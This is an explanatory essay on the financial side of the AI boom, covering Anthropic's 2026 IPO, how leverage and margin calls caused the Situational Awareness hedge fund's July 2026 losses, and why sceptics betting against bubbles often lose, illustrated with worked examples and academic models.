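On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it sold 980 million at $83. Demand was stronger than expected even though the market was falling, with US indexes at seven-month lows when the shares started trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

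| Date in November and December 2026 | Share price | Against the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 4 December | About $120 | About +45% |

Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the first day's closing price, and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives the two prices for 24 November. Large institutions usually get most of the shares sold at the offer price, while most other people have to buy once trading begins. Someone who bought at the first trade had lost 27% by the close on 24 November but was about 8% ahead on 4 December.

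Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) linked the early fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares, rising interest rates and worries about the cost of computing. Those causes do not explain why Anthropic missed the rally in AI shares on 23 November. Its shares were then worth about 40 times the company's sales over the past year. Forge cites third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, and annualising that figure gives a multiple nearer 22, so whether the price looked high depended heavily on how much growth a buyer expected.

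Banks had also stopped supporting the price. The banks that run an offering usually sell more shares than the company has issued, here 15% more. They buy the extra shares in the market if the price falls, which supports the price, or from the company at the offer price if it rises. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks had taken all 147 million extra shares from the company. That brought the offering to $93.5 billion and, as Reuters noted, removed a potential source of support four days before the shares fell below $83.

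While Anthropic's share price was falling, Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that, like most new listings, it "probably came in overpriced". Analysts at Canaccord, a brokerage that was not among the banks selling the offering, had set a price target of $135 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). By 4 December the offer price looked too low. If Anthropic could have sold its 1.1 billion shares at $120, it would have raised about $41 billion more.

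The shares rose about 47% between 24 November and 4 December, while the S&P 500 gained roughly 1%. A company's prospects rarely improve that much in seven trading days. Such large swings may be partly due to the small offering, which contained only about 6% of the company's shares. Most holders of the rest could not sell until staggered later dates, so a small group of buyers and sellers still set the company's valuation. Short sellers could now take part, but they had to borrow from that small supply. Miller's argument therefore still partly applies to a newly listed company, but it weakens as more shares reach the market.

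So far, the private investors' optimism has held up. The lowest public price, $75.61, was 28% above what the Series H investors had paid six months earlier. Sceptics who thought a lack of short sellers had inflated the $965 billion valuation would have expected the shares to fall below it once anyone could sell. They didn't, but two weeks of trading in 6% of the shares is a weak test. Anthropic is also unusually successful, and Dataminr and Glean have not faced the same test.

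### Other AI listings

An early fall below the offer price is a poor guide to later returns. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012 and lost more than half their value within four months, but they were back above the offer price the following year. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, and its shares fell below their offer price about a month later, Reuters reported.

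Three companies have been listed for longer: CoreWeave; C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses; and Arm, which designs the processors in most phones and an increasing number of AI servers. Returns run to the end of 2025 and exclude dividends.

| Company | Listed | Offer price | First-day close | End of 2025 | Return from offer price | Return from first-day close | S&P 500 since listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
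| C3.ai | December 2020 | $42 | $92.49 | About $14 | −67% | −85% | +86% |
| Arm | September 2023 | $51 | $63.59 | About $109 | +114% | +71% | +52% |
| CoreWeave | March 2025 | $40 | $40 | About $72 | +80% | +80% | +23% |

CoreWeave had hoped to sell its shares for $47 to $55 when it listed, but it had to cut the price to $40, and the shares did not rise on the first day. By June 2025 they had closed above $180. Optimists who bought then had lost about 60% by the end of the year, though those who had bought at the listing price still had a gain.

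C3.ai's share price more than doubled on its first day of trading, and its stock-market symbol, "AI", was a large part of its appeal. Investors who bought because they expected businesses to start spending heavily on AI soon were right about the industry, but after ChatGPT arrived two years later, most of the spending went to other companies.

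## What happens when optimists bet with borrowed money

An investor who bought C3.ai shares with savings could lose most of the money, but could also wait years for a recovery. Someone who borrows to buy shares gives up that freedom, because the lender can demand more collateral just when the price is low. In July 2026 this happened to Situational Awareness, the best-known hedge fund betting on AI, within days of reporting a gain of more than 400% for the first half of the year. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, and most of them can borrow and sell short.)

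### How borrowing multiplies a loss

The leverage ratio is the value of an investor's holdings divided by the investor's own money. Someone who adds a $75 loan to $25 of savings owns $100 of shares, a ratio of 4. If the shares fall by 10% they are worth $90, and after repaying the loan the investor would have $15. The 10% fall has cost 40% of the savings:

loss on own money ≈ leverage ratio × fall in price

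The formula leaves out interest. At 5% a year the loan costs $3.75, so the shares have to rise by 3.75% before the investor earns anything. A 25% fall leaves the investor with nothing, as does a 20% fall if the ratio is 5. Press reports sometimes describe borrowing three dollars for every dollar of one's own as three times leverage, although the ratio is 4.

The ratio also changes with the share price. After the 10% fall, the investor has $15 behind $90 of shares, so the ratio rises from 4 to 6, and another 10% fall would cost 60% of the remaining $15. After a 10% rise, the investor has $35 behind $110 of shares, a ratio of about 3.1, and would have to borrow another $30 to buy more shares to get back to 4. An investor who wants to keep the ratio constant therefore has to buy after every rise and sell after every fall.

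### From one margin call to the next

A hedge fund usually borrows from banks' prime brokerage departments, which hold its shares as collateral and set a minimum for the fund's own money. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own and borrows $30 billion to hold $40 billion of AI shares. Its banks require its own money to be at least 20% of the value of the shares, and every $1 billion of shares it sells pushes the price down by 0.5%.

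Bad news then lowers the share price by 10%. The fund now has $36 billion of shares and $6 billion of equity, or 16.7%, which is below the minimum, so the banks make a margin call. The fund has no spare cash, so it sells $6 billion of shares to repay loans. That sale lowers the price by another 3%, and the fund falls below the minimum again.

| Round | Fall in price | Value of shares | Fund's own money | Shares it must sell |
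|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad news) | 10% | $36.0bn | $6.0bn | $6.0bn |
| 2 | 3.0% | $29.1bn | $5.1bn | $3.6bn |
| 3 | 1.8% | $25.0bn | $4.6bn | $1.8bn |
| 4 | 0.9% | $23.0bn | $4.4bn | $0.9bn |

The sales get smaller each time and stop when the fund has about $4.3 billion left, a loss of 57%. The news alone would have cost it 40%. The shares end about 16% down, and more than a third of that fall comes from the fund's own selling. If each $1 billion sold moved the price by 1% instead of 0.5%, the fund would lose about 86% and the shares would fall by about 30% on the same news.

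The fund's lenders and rivals can make this worse. Semafor, a news site, compared the July episode with Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 and left its slowest lenders with the losses. Each lender therefore has reason to demand collateral before the others do. Traders who work out what the fund owns can short those shares and wait for it to sell. The blog Streetwise Professor traces the same sequence of falling prices and margin calls back to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

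The spiral of forced selling can end abruptly if someone with cash takes over the whole portfolio. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, described a substantial relief rally on 30 July, the day news broke of such a deal for Situational Awareness. A forced seller had left the market, though the prospects of AI companies had not changed overnight.

### How much to stake

A good forecast tells an investor which way to bet, but not how much. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes a bettor's wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a bet that pays even money, the Kelly rule is:

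share of wealth to stake = probability of winning − probability of losing

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the bettor knows it, the rule gives 60% − 40% = 20%. If the bettor starts with $100 and bets on heads 100 times, the most likely result is 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake on each toss | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $724 |
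| 20% (Kelly) | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | $78 | About $220,000 |
| 50% | $3 | About $1.4 million |

The bettor who stakes 50% on each toss has an advantage every time, but is nearly broke after winning 60 tosses out of 100. A win followed by a loss turns $100 into $150 and then $75, and the wins are not frequent enough to make up for that. The average result is very large only because a tiny number of very lucky runs would produce enormous sums. Staking everything is worse, since the first loss ends the game and the chance of winning ten tosses in a row is 0.6%.

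For shares, the equivalent rule is:

best leverage ratio = expected yearly return above the interest rate ÷ variance of the return

Take an optimist who expects AI shares to beat the interest rate by 30% a year, with a standard deviation of 50% and therefore a variance of 0.25. The best ratio of shares to savings is 0.30 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2, so even this very confident investor should borrow only 20 cents for each dollar of savings. Keeping the ratio at 4 would typically turn $100 into about $45 after a year, even if the forecast was right. The optimist would have to expect a return 100 percentage points above the interest rate to justify a ratio of 4.

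The Kelly rule depends on an accurate forecast. If the true figure is 15% rather than 30%, the best ratio is 0.6, and the investor should keep 40% of the money out of AI shares. Many professionals therefore stake half the Kelly amount. In the coin example, the 10% stake lowers the growth rate by about a quarter but makes the swings much smaller.

### Traders who saw the news a day early

In November 2023 Elm Wealth, an investment firm, tested whether people could profit from knowing the news in advance. Its founder, Victor Haghani, had been a partner at Long-Term Capital Management. The firm's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the experiment. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, had inspired it with his conjecture that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year.

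The 118 players were young adults with training in finance, mostly graduate students at four selective American universities. Each received $50 and saw *Wall Street Journal* front pages from 15 days, one in each year from 2008 to 2022, with market prices blacked out. A third of the days had employment reports, a third had announcements by the US central bank, and the rest were random, all from the more volatile half of trading days. For each page, players could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds at the closing prices from before the news, and Elm Wealth settled the bets at the next day's closing prices. Players could use leverage of up to 50 times on each, and took home their final balance, up to $100.

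The players gained 3.2% on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 45% lost money and 16% went bust. They chose the right direction on 51.5% of roughly 2,000 trades. They were right on 56.2% of bond trades and 48.2% of share trades, but they traded shares more often. The market often fell on news that seemed good, presumably because investors had expected better.

The players sized their bets as badly as they guessed. On about 30% of trading days they used total leverage of more than 20 times, and the size of their bets bore no relation to how often they were right. Elm Wealth calculated the results of the same guesses with constant leverage of 6 times for shares and 8 times for bonds, close to the Kelly rule for someone who is right 55% of the time. The average gain would have been 10%, a modest improvement, but nobody would have gone bust, and only 4% of players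 would have lost more than half their stake, compared with about 28% in the actual experiment.

Five experienced traders also played the game, though without supervision. All of them made money, with an average gain of 130% and a median of 60%. They were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. Elm Wealth chose these five for their success, so their results are weak evidence about traders in general, but the contrast with the students suggests that people can learn both to forecast and to size their bets.

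Elm Wealth then put the game on its website, where people play with a million imaginary dollars. Among the first 1,500 players or so, the median loss was about 30% and 36% went bust, more than twice the share among the paid players. *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reports that about 60,000 people had played by June 2026, and that on average they still did substantially worse than the paid players. Elm Wealth attributes this to the play money, which is plausible, but the paid players also had more financial training than the general public and played under supervision, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money. The paid players weren't risking their own savings either.

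The 2026 follow-up is a cleaner test of bet size. Elm Wealth had several AI models play ten rounds each from a starting balance of $1 million. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right direction 55.3% of the time, better than the students, but used average leverage of about 15 times for shares and 18 times for bonds and ended with $530,322. Its average daily gain was 8.3% and the standard deviation was 53.3%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, so:

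0.083 − 0.533² ÷ 2 ≈ −0.06

The model made money on the average day, but its capital still shrank by about 6% a day in compound terms. Elm Wealth then gave the model the firm's book on investment sizing. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 57.9%, but it cut its leverage to between 3 and 4 times and finished with $1,297,241. Elm Wealth has an interest in showing that its book works, and ten rounds on the same 15 days is a small sample. But excessive leverage can turn an average daily gain into a compound loss whether or not the book works.

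### An essay becomes a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), he argued that capabilities were growing exponentially with data and computing power, that AI would soon match and then exceed human intelligence, and that only a few hundred people had noticed. He based his investments on this forecast, since companies would need vast quantities of chips, memory, data centres and electricity if AI advanced that fast.

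He launched a fund of the same name that year, with money from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. It bought shares in chip, data-centre and power companies and shorted companies it expected AI to hurt, which later included software makers such as Adobe. An adviser to the fund told Goldman that the fund bought shares during the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025. ForkLog, a news site, reports that the fund required at least $25 million from each investor and locked the money in for two years.

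The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 rose about 6%, and by October it managed more than $1.5 billion. The Free Press (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2026 that the fund had gained 1,000% since it opened, including 270% in the first five months of that year. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that in late July the fund told investors it had made 439% in the first half of 2026, and asked for new money by 1 August. To go from 270% to 439%, the fund would have had to gain about 46% in June alone (5.39 ÷ 3.70 = 1.46).

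Funds rarely gain 46% in a month without borrowing. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a report that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, a leverage ratio between 4 and 5. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, but Barclays turned it away because it was too exposed to a single sector.

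With a leverage ratio of 4 on volatile shares, Aschenbrenner's fund was probably well past full Kelly, even by his own forecast. In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that if markets fully priced in human-level AI overnight, "you could maybe make 100x". Someone who gave that a decent chance within a few years could reach a very high leverage ratio with the Kelly rule, but the rule also requires the forecaster to allow for being wrong, and for prices moving the wrong way first. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly." The Free Press explains the phrase as seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk, but Kelly's rule is designed to avoid ruin.

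### The last week of July 2026

Semiconductor shares worldwide fell 13.2% in July and South Korea's market fell 23.7%, according to Cambridge Associates' *Last Month at a Glance* (2026), which attributed part of the Korean fall to investors' borrowing. The fund's favourites fell further, with SK Hynix, CoreWeave, Nebius, SanDisk and Micron each down more than 35% (PPC Land, 2026). The software shares it had shorted rose at the same time, so short positions that should have limited its losses added to them. This was a reversal of earlier winners and losers rather than a general crash. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) notes that the S&P 500 stayed near its record while an index that bets on recent winners against recent losers fell 17.4% in four days.

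Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were shorting the same shares. Aschenbrenner tried to sell private holdings, including a $3.5 billion part of the fund's stake in Anthropic, but Roytburg reports that the deal failed. On the night of Wednesday 29 July he negotiated with two larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium. Citadel bought most of the listed shares before the market opened on Thursday, for more than 10% below their market value.

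Leverage multiplies the loss from selling at a discount, just as it multiplies the loss from a fall in prices. At a leverage ratio of 4, selling a portfolio at 10% below its market value costs the owner 40% of their remaining money. Some of the shares recovered almost immediately, and The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* reports that Citadel's main fund rose 5.9%. Citadel's advantage was having cash on a day when Aschenbrenner needed it, which didn't require a better forecast of AI.

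In a letter to investors that Thursday, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and wrote that the fund had come closer to permanent losses than was acceptable. Sen and Saini (2026), reporting for Reuters, quote his comparison with a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The comparison fits in that fear of the fund having to sell helped make it sell. But the run came from lenders and rival traders. If the lock-up terms that ForkLog describes applied, most of the fund's own investors could not have withdrawn their money.

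### What Citadel bought, and what the $45 billion counted

Reports disagree about how much of its portfolio of listed shares the fund sold to Citadel. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) says Citadel bought the entire portfolio, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) says the majority, and Sen and Saini say the bulk. Another Hedgeweek account, based on Reuters reporting, says Citadel bought only the shares the fund had financed through prime brokers. That version fits best with PPC Land's report that the fund kept some listed shares free of debt. If the financed shares made up most of the portfolio, "majority" and "bulk" are also correct, and only "entire" is wrong.

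The fund's size before the fall is harder to establish. Most reports say $45 billion. The Decoder describes this as assets, which could include shares bought with loans, but Roytburg describes it as capital, which would mean the investors' own money. Hedgeweek, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the fund managed more than $20 billion. The Israeli news site CTech, citing Reuters, puts the fund's listed shares at roughly $16 billion and says they lost 67% in July.

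One way to reconcile the figures is to treat the $16 billion as the fund's own money in listed shares and add its Anthropic stake of about $5 billion, which gives $21 billion, consistent with "more than $20 billion". The rest of the $45 billion, about $24 billion, would be loans. The fund would then have held $40 billion of listed shares, 2.5 times the $16 billion of its own money in them, and a 27% fall would have cost it 67% of that money. That would leave $5.3 billion plus the $5 billion in Anthropic, close to the $10 billion the fund reportedly had afterwards.

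This reading is an inference with two weaknesses. It implies less borrowing than Roytburg reports, though a fund that borrowed four dollars for each of its own could hardly have survived falls of 35%. It also applies the 67% loss only to the listed shares, whereas Sen and Saini apply it to the whole fund. If the whole fund lost 67% and had $10 billion left, it must have started July with about $30 billion, a figure that appears in none of these reports. Either way, the popular figure of a $35 billion loss is probably too high, because part of the drop from $45 billion to $10 billion came from repaying loans.

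### Trading again

The fund stayed open after removing its borrowing and short positions. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown* reports that Aschenbrenner promised to stop using bank loans and to change how he managed risk. In August the fund put $400 million into Source Foundry, a chip-manufacturing start-up. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reports that the SEC also asked major banks that month for information on the fund's trading. Such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing, and the fund said it would cooperate.

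It resumed buying listed shares in September. At the end of that month its disclosed holdings included more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and smaller stakes in IREN and several other data-centre or energy companies. It also held call options on Nebius and others, which are paid rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A call option can multiply gains much as a loan does, but the loss is limited, as with a put, and no lender can make a margin call.

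In October SharonAI fell 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. The fund may have sold before then, since the filing covers only its holdings on 30 September. If it kept its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. If a fund with the same mix of holdings had borrowed to scale them all up to a ratio of 4, it would have lost about 10% of its own money on SharonAI. The October falls also make it harder to argue that the fund would have been fine if its lenders had waited. It would have avoided the discount in July, but an investor who held such shares through the autumn lost heavily again.

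Keeping the Anthropic stake turned out well. If the $5 billion estimate was based on Anthropic's May funding round, the stake was worth about $7 billion at the offer price in November and about $10 billion on 4 December, as much as the whole fund was worth after the July sale. Had the $3.5 billion sale of Anthropic shares gone through in July, the fund would have missed about $3.6 billion of that gain. The fund kept the shares more through luck than foresight, because a buyer for them dropped out and Citadel wanted the listed shares.

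In his November letter, Aschenbrenner described the fund's new approach to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." This is close to the principle behind the Kelly rule, that a bettor must never risk being unable to place the next bet. He is still an optimist and forecast that the leading AI companies would have annualised revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Hedgeweek reported that month that he was discussing new loans with banks. The fund now has about 30 employees, up from eight in June, and is looking for a chief risk officer.

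### What the fund's investors earned

Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports from the same letter that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September. Together these figures reveal how far it had risen by the end of June. Each dollar invested on 1 January was worth $1.885 on 30 September, after losing 65% of its value since 30 June:

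value on 30 June × 0.35 = $1.885

value on 30 June = $1.885 ÷ 0.35 = $5.39

The implied gain for the first half is 439%, the same figure the fund gave its investors in July. The 65% loss that followed can't be subtracted from that gain to get 374%, because it applies to a much larger sum.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s figures also suggest that $100 invested when the fund opened had grown to about $297 by the end of 2025. This assumes that the fund had gained 1,000% since opening by the end of May 2026, and 270% since the start of that year.

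| Joined | Value of $100 on 30 June 2026 | Value on 30 September 2026 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch in 2024 | About $1,600 | About $560 | About +460% |
| 1 January 2026 | $539 | $188.50 | +88.5% |
| 1 July 2026 | $100 | $35 | −65% |

All three groups backed the same manager and forecast. Those who joined at the launch still had several times what they put in, but those who joined on 1 July would need a gain of 186% to break even.

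The 88.5% is a time-weighted return, the return on one dollar left in the fund for the whole period. It doesn't depend on how much money investors had in the fund at each point. A money-weighted return counts each dollar from the day it entered the fund, so quarters when investors had more money in the fund affect it more.

Suppose someone put in $100 on 1 January, was impressed, and added $300 on 1 July. By 30 September the first payment was worth $188.50 and the second $105, so the investor had $293.50 after paying in $400. The time-weighted return is still +88.5%, or about 24% a quarter. The money-weighted return is the constant rate *r* at which the payments would have grown to the same final amount:

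100 × (1 + r)³ + 300 × (1 + r) = 293.50

The solution is about −19.5% per quarter. This investor lost more than 25% of the money even though the fund performed very well over the nine months.

Analysts usually judge managers by the time-weighted return, because managers do not control when investors send money. That reason is weaker when the manager asks for new money after a 439% gain, as Aschenbrenner did in July. New money probably accounted for much of the fund's growth, because even a 439% gain would have turned the $1.5 billion it managed in October 2025 into only about $8 billion, and it had $20 billion or more before the crash.

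The two measures diverged widely for one of the fund's investors. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, report that the trading firm Jane Street said July had left its stake in Situational Awareness flat for the year, when the fund itself was up about 80%. Adding money during the year would explain the difference. If Jane Street had added $1.19 on 1 July for every dollar it had in the fund on 1 January, that would have been enough to cancel the whole gain.

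## Why sceptics can be right and still lose money

The traders who bet against Situational Awareness in July 2026 made money within days. A sceptic who had made the same bet in the spring could have lost a great deal first, because many of the shares that fell in July had risen steeply in the months before. Sceptics profit only if they can hold their bets until prices fall. Short selling and buying put options, the two usual ways to bet on a fall, go wrong for different reasons.

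### A short sale and a put on the same share

A share might trade at $100, rise 60% to $160 over a year, and then fall 50% to $80 the next. A sceptic who thought it overpriced at the start would have been right, since it ended 20% lower.

Under US rules, someone who sells the share short at $100 must add at least $50 to the proceeds, so the broker starts with $150 as collateral. If the share price is P, the seller's own money is 150 − P, and the broker has to make a margin call when that is less than 30% of the price:

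150 − P < 0.30 × P, which means P > $115.38

A rise of just over 15% forces out a seller with no spare cash, who has to buy the share back at about $115 and loses $15 of the original $50 long before the price falls. Keeping the position open through the peak at $160 takes $108 of the seller's own money in total, which is more than the share cost at the start.

A short position also grows as it loses. If a sceptic with $200 sells one share short at $100, the bet equals half of their money. If the price rises to $160, they have $140 left and owe a share worth $160, so the bet is now 114% of their money. When an optimist buys a share with savings, a losing holding shrinks instead. To bring the bet back to half, the sceptic has to buy back 56% of the share at $160. If the price then falls to $80, the remaining part earns $35 and they finish with $175, compared with $220 if they had done nothing.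 When many short sellers buy back at once, they push the price up further, which traders call a short squeeze.

The owner of a borrowed share also charges a yearly fee, set as a percentage of the share's current price. If the price moves steadily, it averages about $125 over the two years, so a 1% fee costs $2.50. A 10% fee costs $25 and turns the patient sceptic's $20 gain into a $5 loss. Fees tend to be highest on the shares that the most people want to short.

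A put option avoids margin calls and limits the loss to its price, which depends mainly on how much investors expect the share to swing. If the share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 50% and the interest rate is 4%, the Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, gives about $17 for the right to sell at $100 until the end of the first year and about $23 until the end of the second. The one-year put expires worthless because the share is then at $160. The two-year put pays $20 because the share has fallen to $80 by then, so its owner loses $3 despite predicting the fall and choosing a date late enough to include it.

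| Bet | Money put up | Position at $160 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sale, no spare cash | $50 | Bought back earlier, at $115 | −$15 |
| Short sale, held throughout | $200 | Down $60 | +$20 |
| Short sale, cut back to half of capital at $160 | $200 | Down $60 | −$25 |
| One-year put | $17 | Worthless | −$17 |
| Two-year put | $23 | Worth about $5 | −$3 |
| One-year put, then another bought at $160 | $17, then $28 | First put worthless | +$35 |

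These results leave out fees and the interest on collateral. Only two of the six bets made money. In one, the sceptic needed enough cash to cover a temporary loss of $60. In the other, the sceptic had already lost an entire stake and had to put up a larger one.

CoreWeave's shares took a similar path in 2025. A sceptic who shorted them at about $111 at the end of May would have been down about 65% by the third week of June but up 35% by December, before borrowing costs.

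### Why clients leave before the price falls

Most professional sceptics bet with other people's money, so they depend on their clients' patience as well as their own. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why that patience tends to run out at the worst time. It uses "arbitrage" broadly to mean buying what is too cheap or selling what is too expensive and waiting for the price to correct.

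A fund's clients do not understand the trade well enough to judge it, so they judge the manager by past returns. A loss could be due to bad luck, a mispricing that has grown, or a manager who is less able than they thought. The second would be a reason to invest more. But since clients cannot tell which explanation is true, it is sensible for them to trust the manager less and withdraw some money, just as the trade becomes more attractive.

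Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example. An asset is worth $1, and pessimistic traders would on their own push its price down to 70 cents. Specialists invest 20 cents for each unit of the asset that exists, which holds the price at 90 cents. Then the pessimism deepens, and without the specialists the price would be 60 cents. If clients made good the specialists' losses, the specialists could hold the price at 80 cents. Suppose instead that clients respond to a 10% loss by withdrawing a further 2%, so the fund shrinks by 12%. The two effects feed on each other:

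specialists' money = 20 × [1 − 1.2 × (1 − new price ÷ 90)] = 16.4 cents

new price = 60 + 16.4 = 76.4 cents

Someone who buys at 76.4 cents makes 31% when the price returns to $1, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 90 cents. Yet the specialists own about 4% less of the asset than before.

The example also works in reverse for an overpriced share, and the specialists retreat further. In this version the share is worth $1 but trades at $1.10, and the specialists keep the value of their short position equal to their capital. If enthusiasm rises by the same amount as pessimism did before, the price goes to about $1.23 and the specialists buy back about 23% of the shares they had sold short. Withdrawals cause only a small part of this. Even if no client withdrew anything, the specialists would buy back 20%, because their position grows while the capital behind it shrinks.

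Funds can restrict withdrawals, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that such restrictions were uncommon because clients did not want to be stuck with a bad manager, and that lenders can demand repayment even when clients can't. They also expect some managers to close positions early because they fear future withdrawals. Stronger restrictions seem to help, since hedge funds that have them recover faster after a bad year. *hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup*, which fits a model to hedge fund data, concludes that restrictions ease the problem without removing it. The sceptics who most need time often have the shortest records, and in that model newer managers give up more returns to build a reputation. The average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46% a year, and those who survive a year give up 0.80%.

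### Why an informed investor may ride a bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that an investor who is certain that shares are overpriced may still do better by owning them than by betting on a fall.

"Bubbles and Crashes" (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a share price that grows faster than the interest rate. The company's prospects justify this growth until some unknown date, after which less informed buyers keep the price rising. Informed investors notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows whether they are among the first or the last to notice. No single investor has enough money to end the bubble, which bursts only when a large enough share of them have sold, or at a final date if they never do. Investors who sell early miss the remaining gains. Those who sell just before the crash earn the most, but not all of them can sell in time.

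The decision depends on the chance of a crash in the next period, and an approximate rule is:

stay invested while chance of a crash < extra growth ÷ size of the fall

Suppose an overpriced share rises 3% a month while cash earns 0.3%, and a crash would take off 30%. The share's monthly gain over cash is 2.7 points, or 9% of the loss in a crash, so holding it for another month beats cash on average if the chance of a crash that month is below 9%. If the chance stayed just under 9%, the probability of a crash within a year would be about 68% (1 − 0.91¹²). An investor could therefore expect a crash within the year and still have good reason to own the share today.

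In Shleifer and Vishny's model, mispricing can last because informed investors run short of money. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's, it lasts because each informed investor prefers to wait for the others to sell, even though together they have enough money to correct the price at any time. This waiting also makes the market sensitive to news that contains little information, because a widely noticed event lets investors sell at the same time. That could help explain why an essay about 2028 coincided with a fall in software shares in February 2026.

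Both models assume that the informed investors are right about value, but a real sceptic does not know that. Sceptics of AI companies have to allow for the possibility that prices will fall later than expected, and also that their forecast for the companies is wrong. A rising price is weak evidence of either.

### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied what sophisticated investors did between 1998 and 2000. They chose 53 hedge fund managers from lists published before the period began, so that later success could not influence the choice, and collected the shareholdings the managers reported to the SEC each quarter. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

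When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, these managers had 31% of their share portfolios in technology, which made up only 21% of the market. They had raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before technology shares almost doubled in five months. The reports leave out short sales, so hidden bets against technology could have offset the holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for such bets by measuring how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found that many funds did sell shares short, but mostly to protect against a fall in the whole market, and that they still gained when technology did well.

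Funds that specialised in short selling were the exception, and even they started singling out technology shares only after July 1999. The main database listed 12 such funds at the end of 1998, and in 2000 short-selling funds held about 0.3% of hedge fund money.

The managers also seem to have sold well. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings showed no similar advantage. This makes it less likely that they bought technology shares because they failed to see the bubble. But the data cover only 12 quarters, and the result is only marginally significant (a t-statistic of 1.87). Investors also could not have copied the portfolio at the time, because the reports of the managers'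 holdings came out weeks after each quarter ended.

*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) also reports that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers of technology shares up to March 2000. Institutions then sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought more.

Of the five largest managers in Brunnermeier and Nagel's sample, Julian Robertson's Tiger Management bet most clearly against technology shares. Robertson thought internet shares were irrationally priced, and Tiger sold almost all its technology shares in 1999. The returns of one Tiger fund suggest that the fund also had a small net bet against technology shares.

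In October 1999, as clients began to leave, Tiger doubled the notice they had to give from three months to six, but the fund still lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals that quarter. On 30 March 2000 Robertson announced that Tiger would close, writing that he did not want to risk clients' money "in a market which I frankly do not understand". The Nasdaq had peaked less than three weeks earlier, so the fall he had forecast was beginning when he decided to close.

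Technology was only part of Tiger's trouble. The firm had lost about $2 billion in one day on the Japanese yen in October 1998, and its large stake in the airline US Airways did badly. A manager with better results elsewhere might have kept enough clients to last a few more months.

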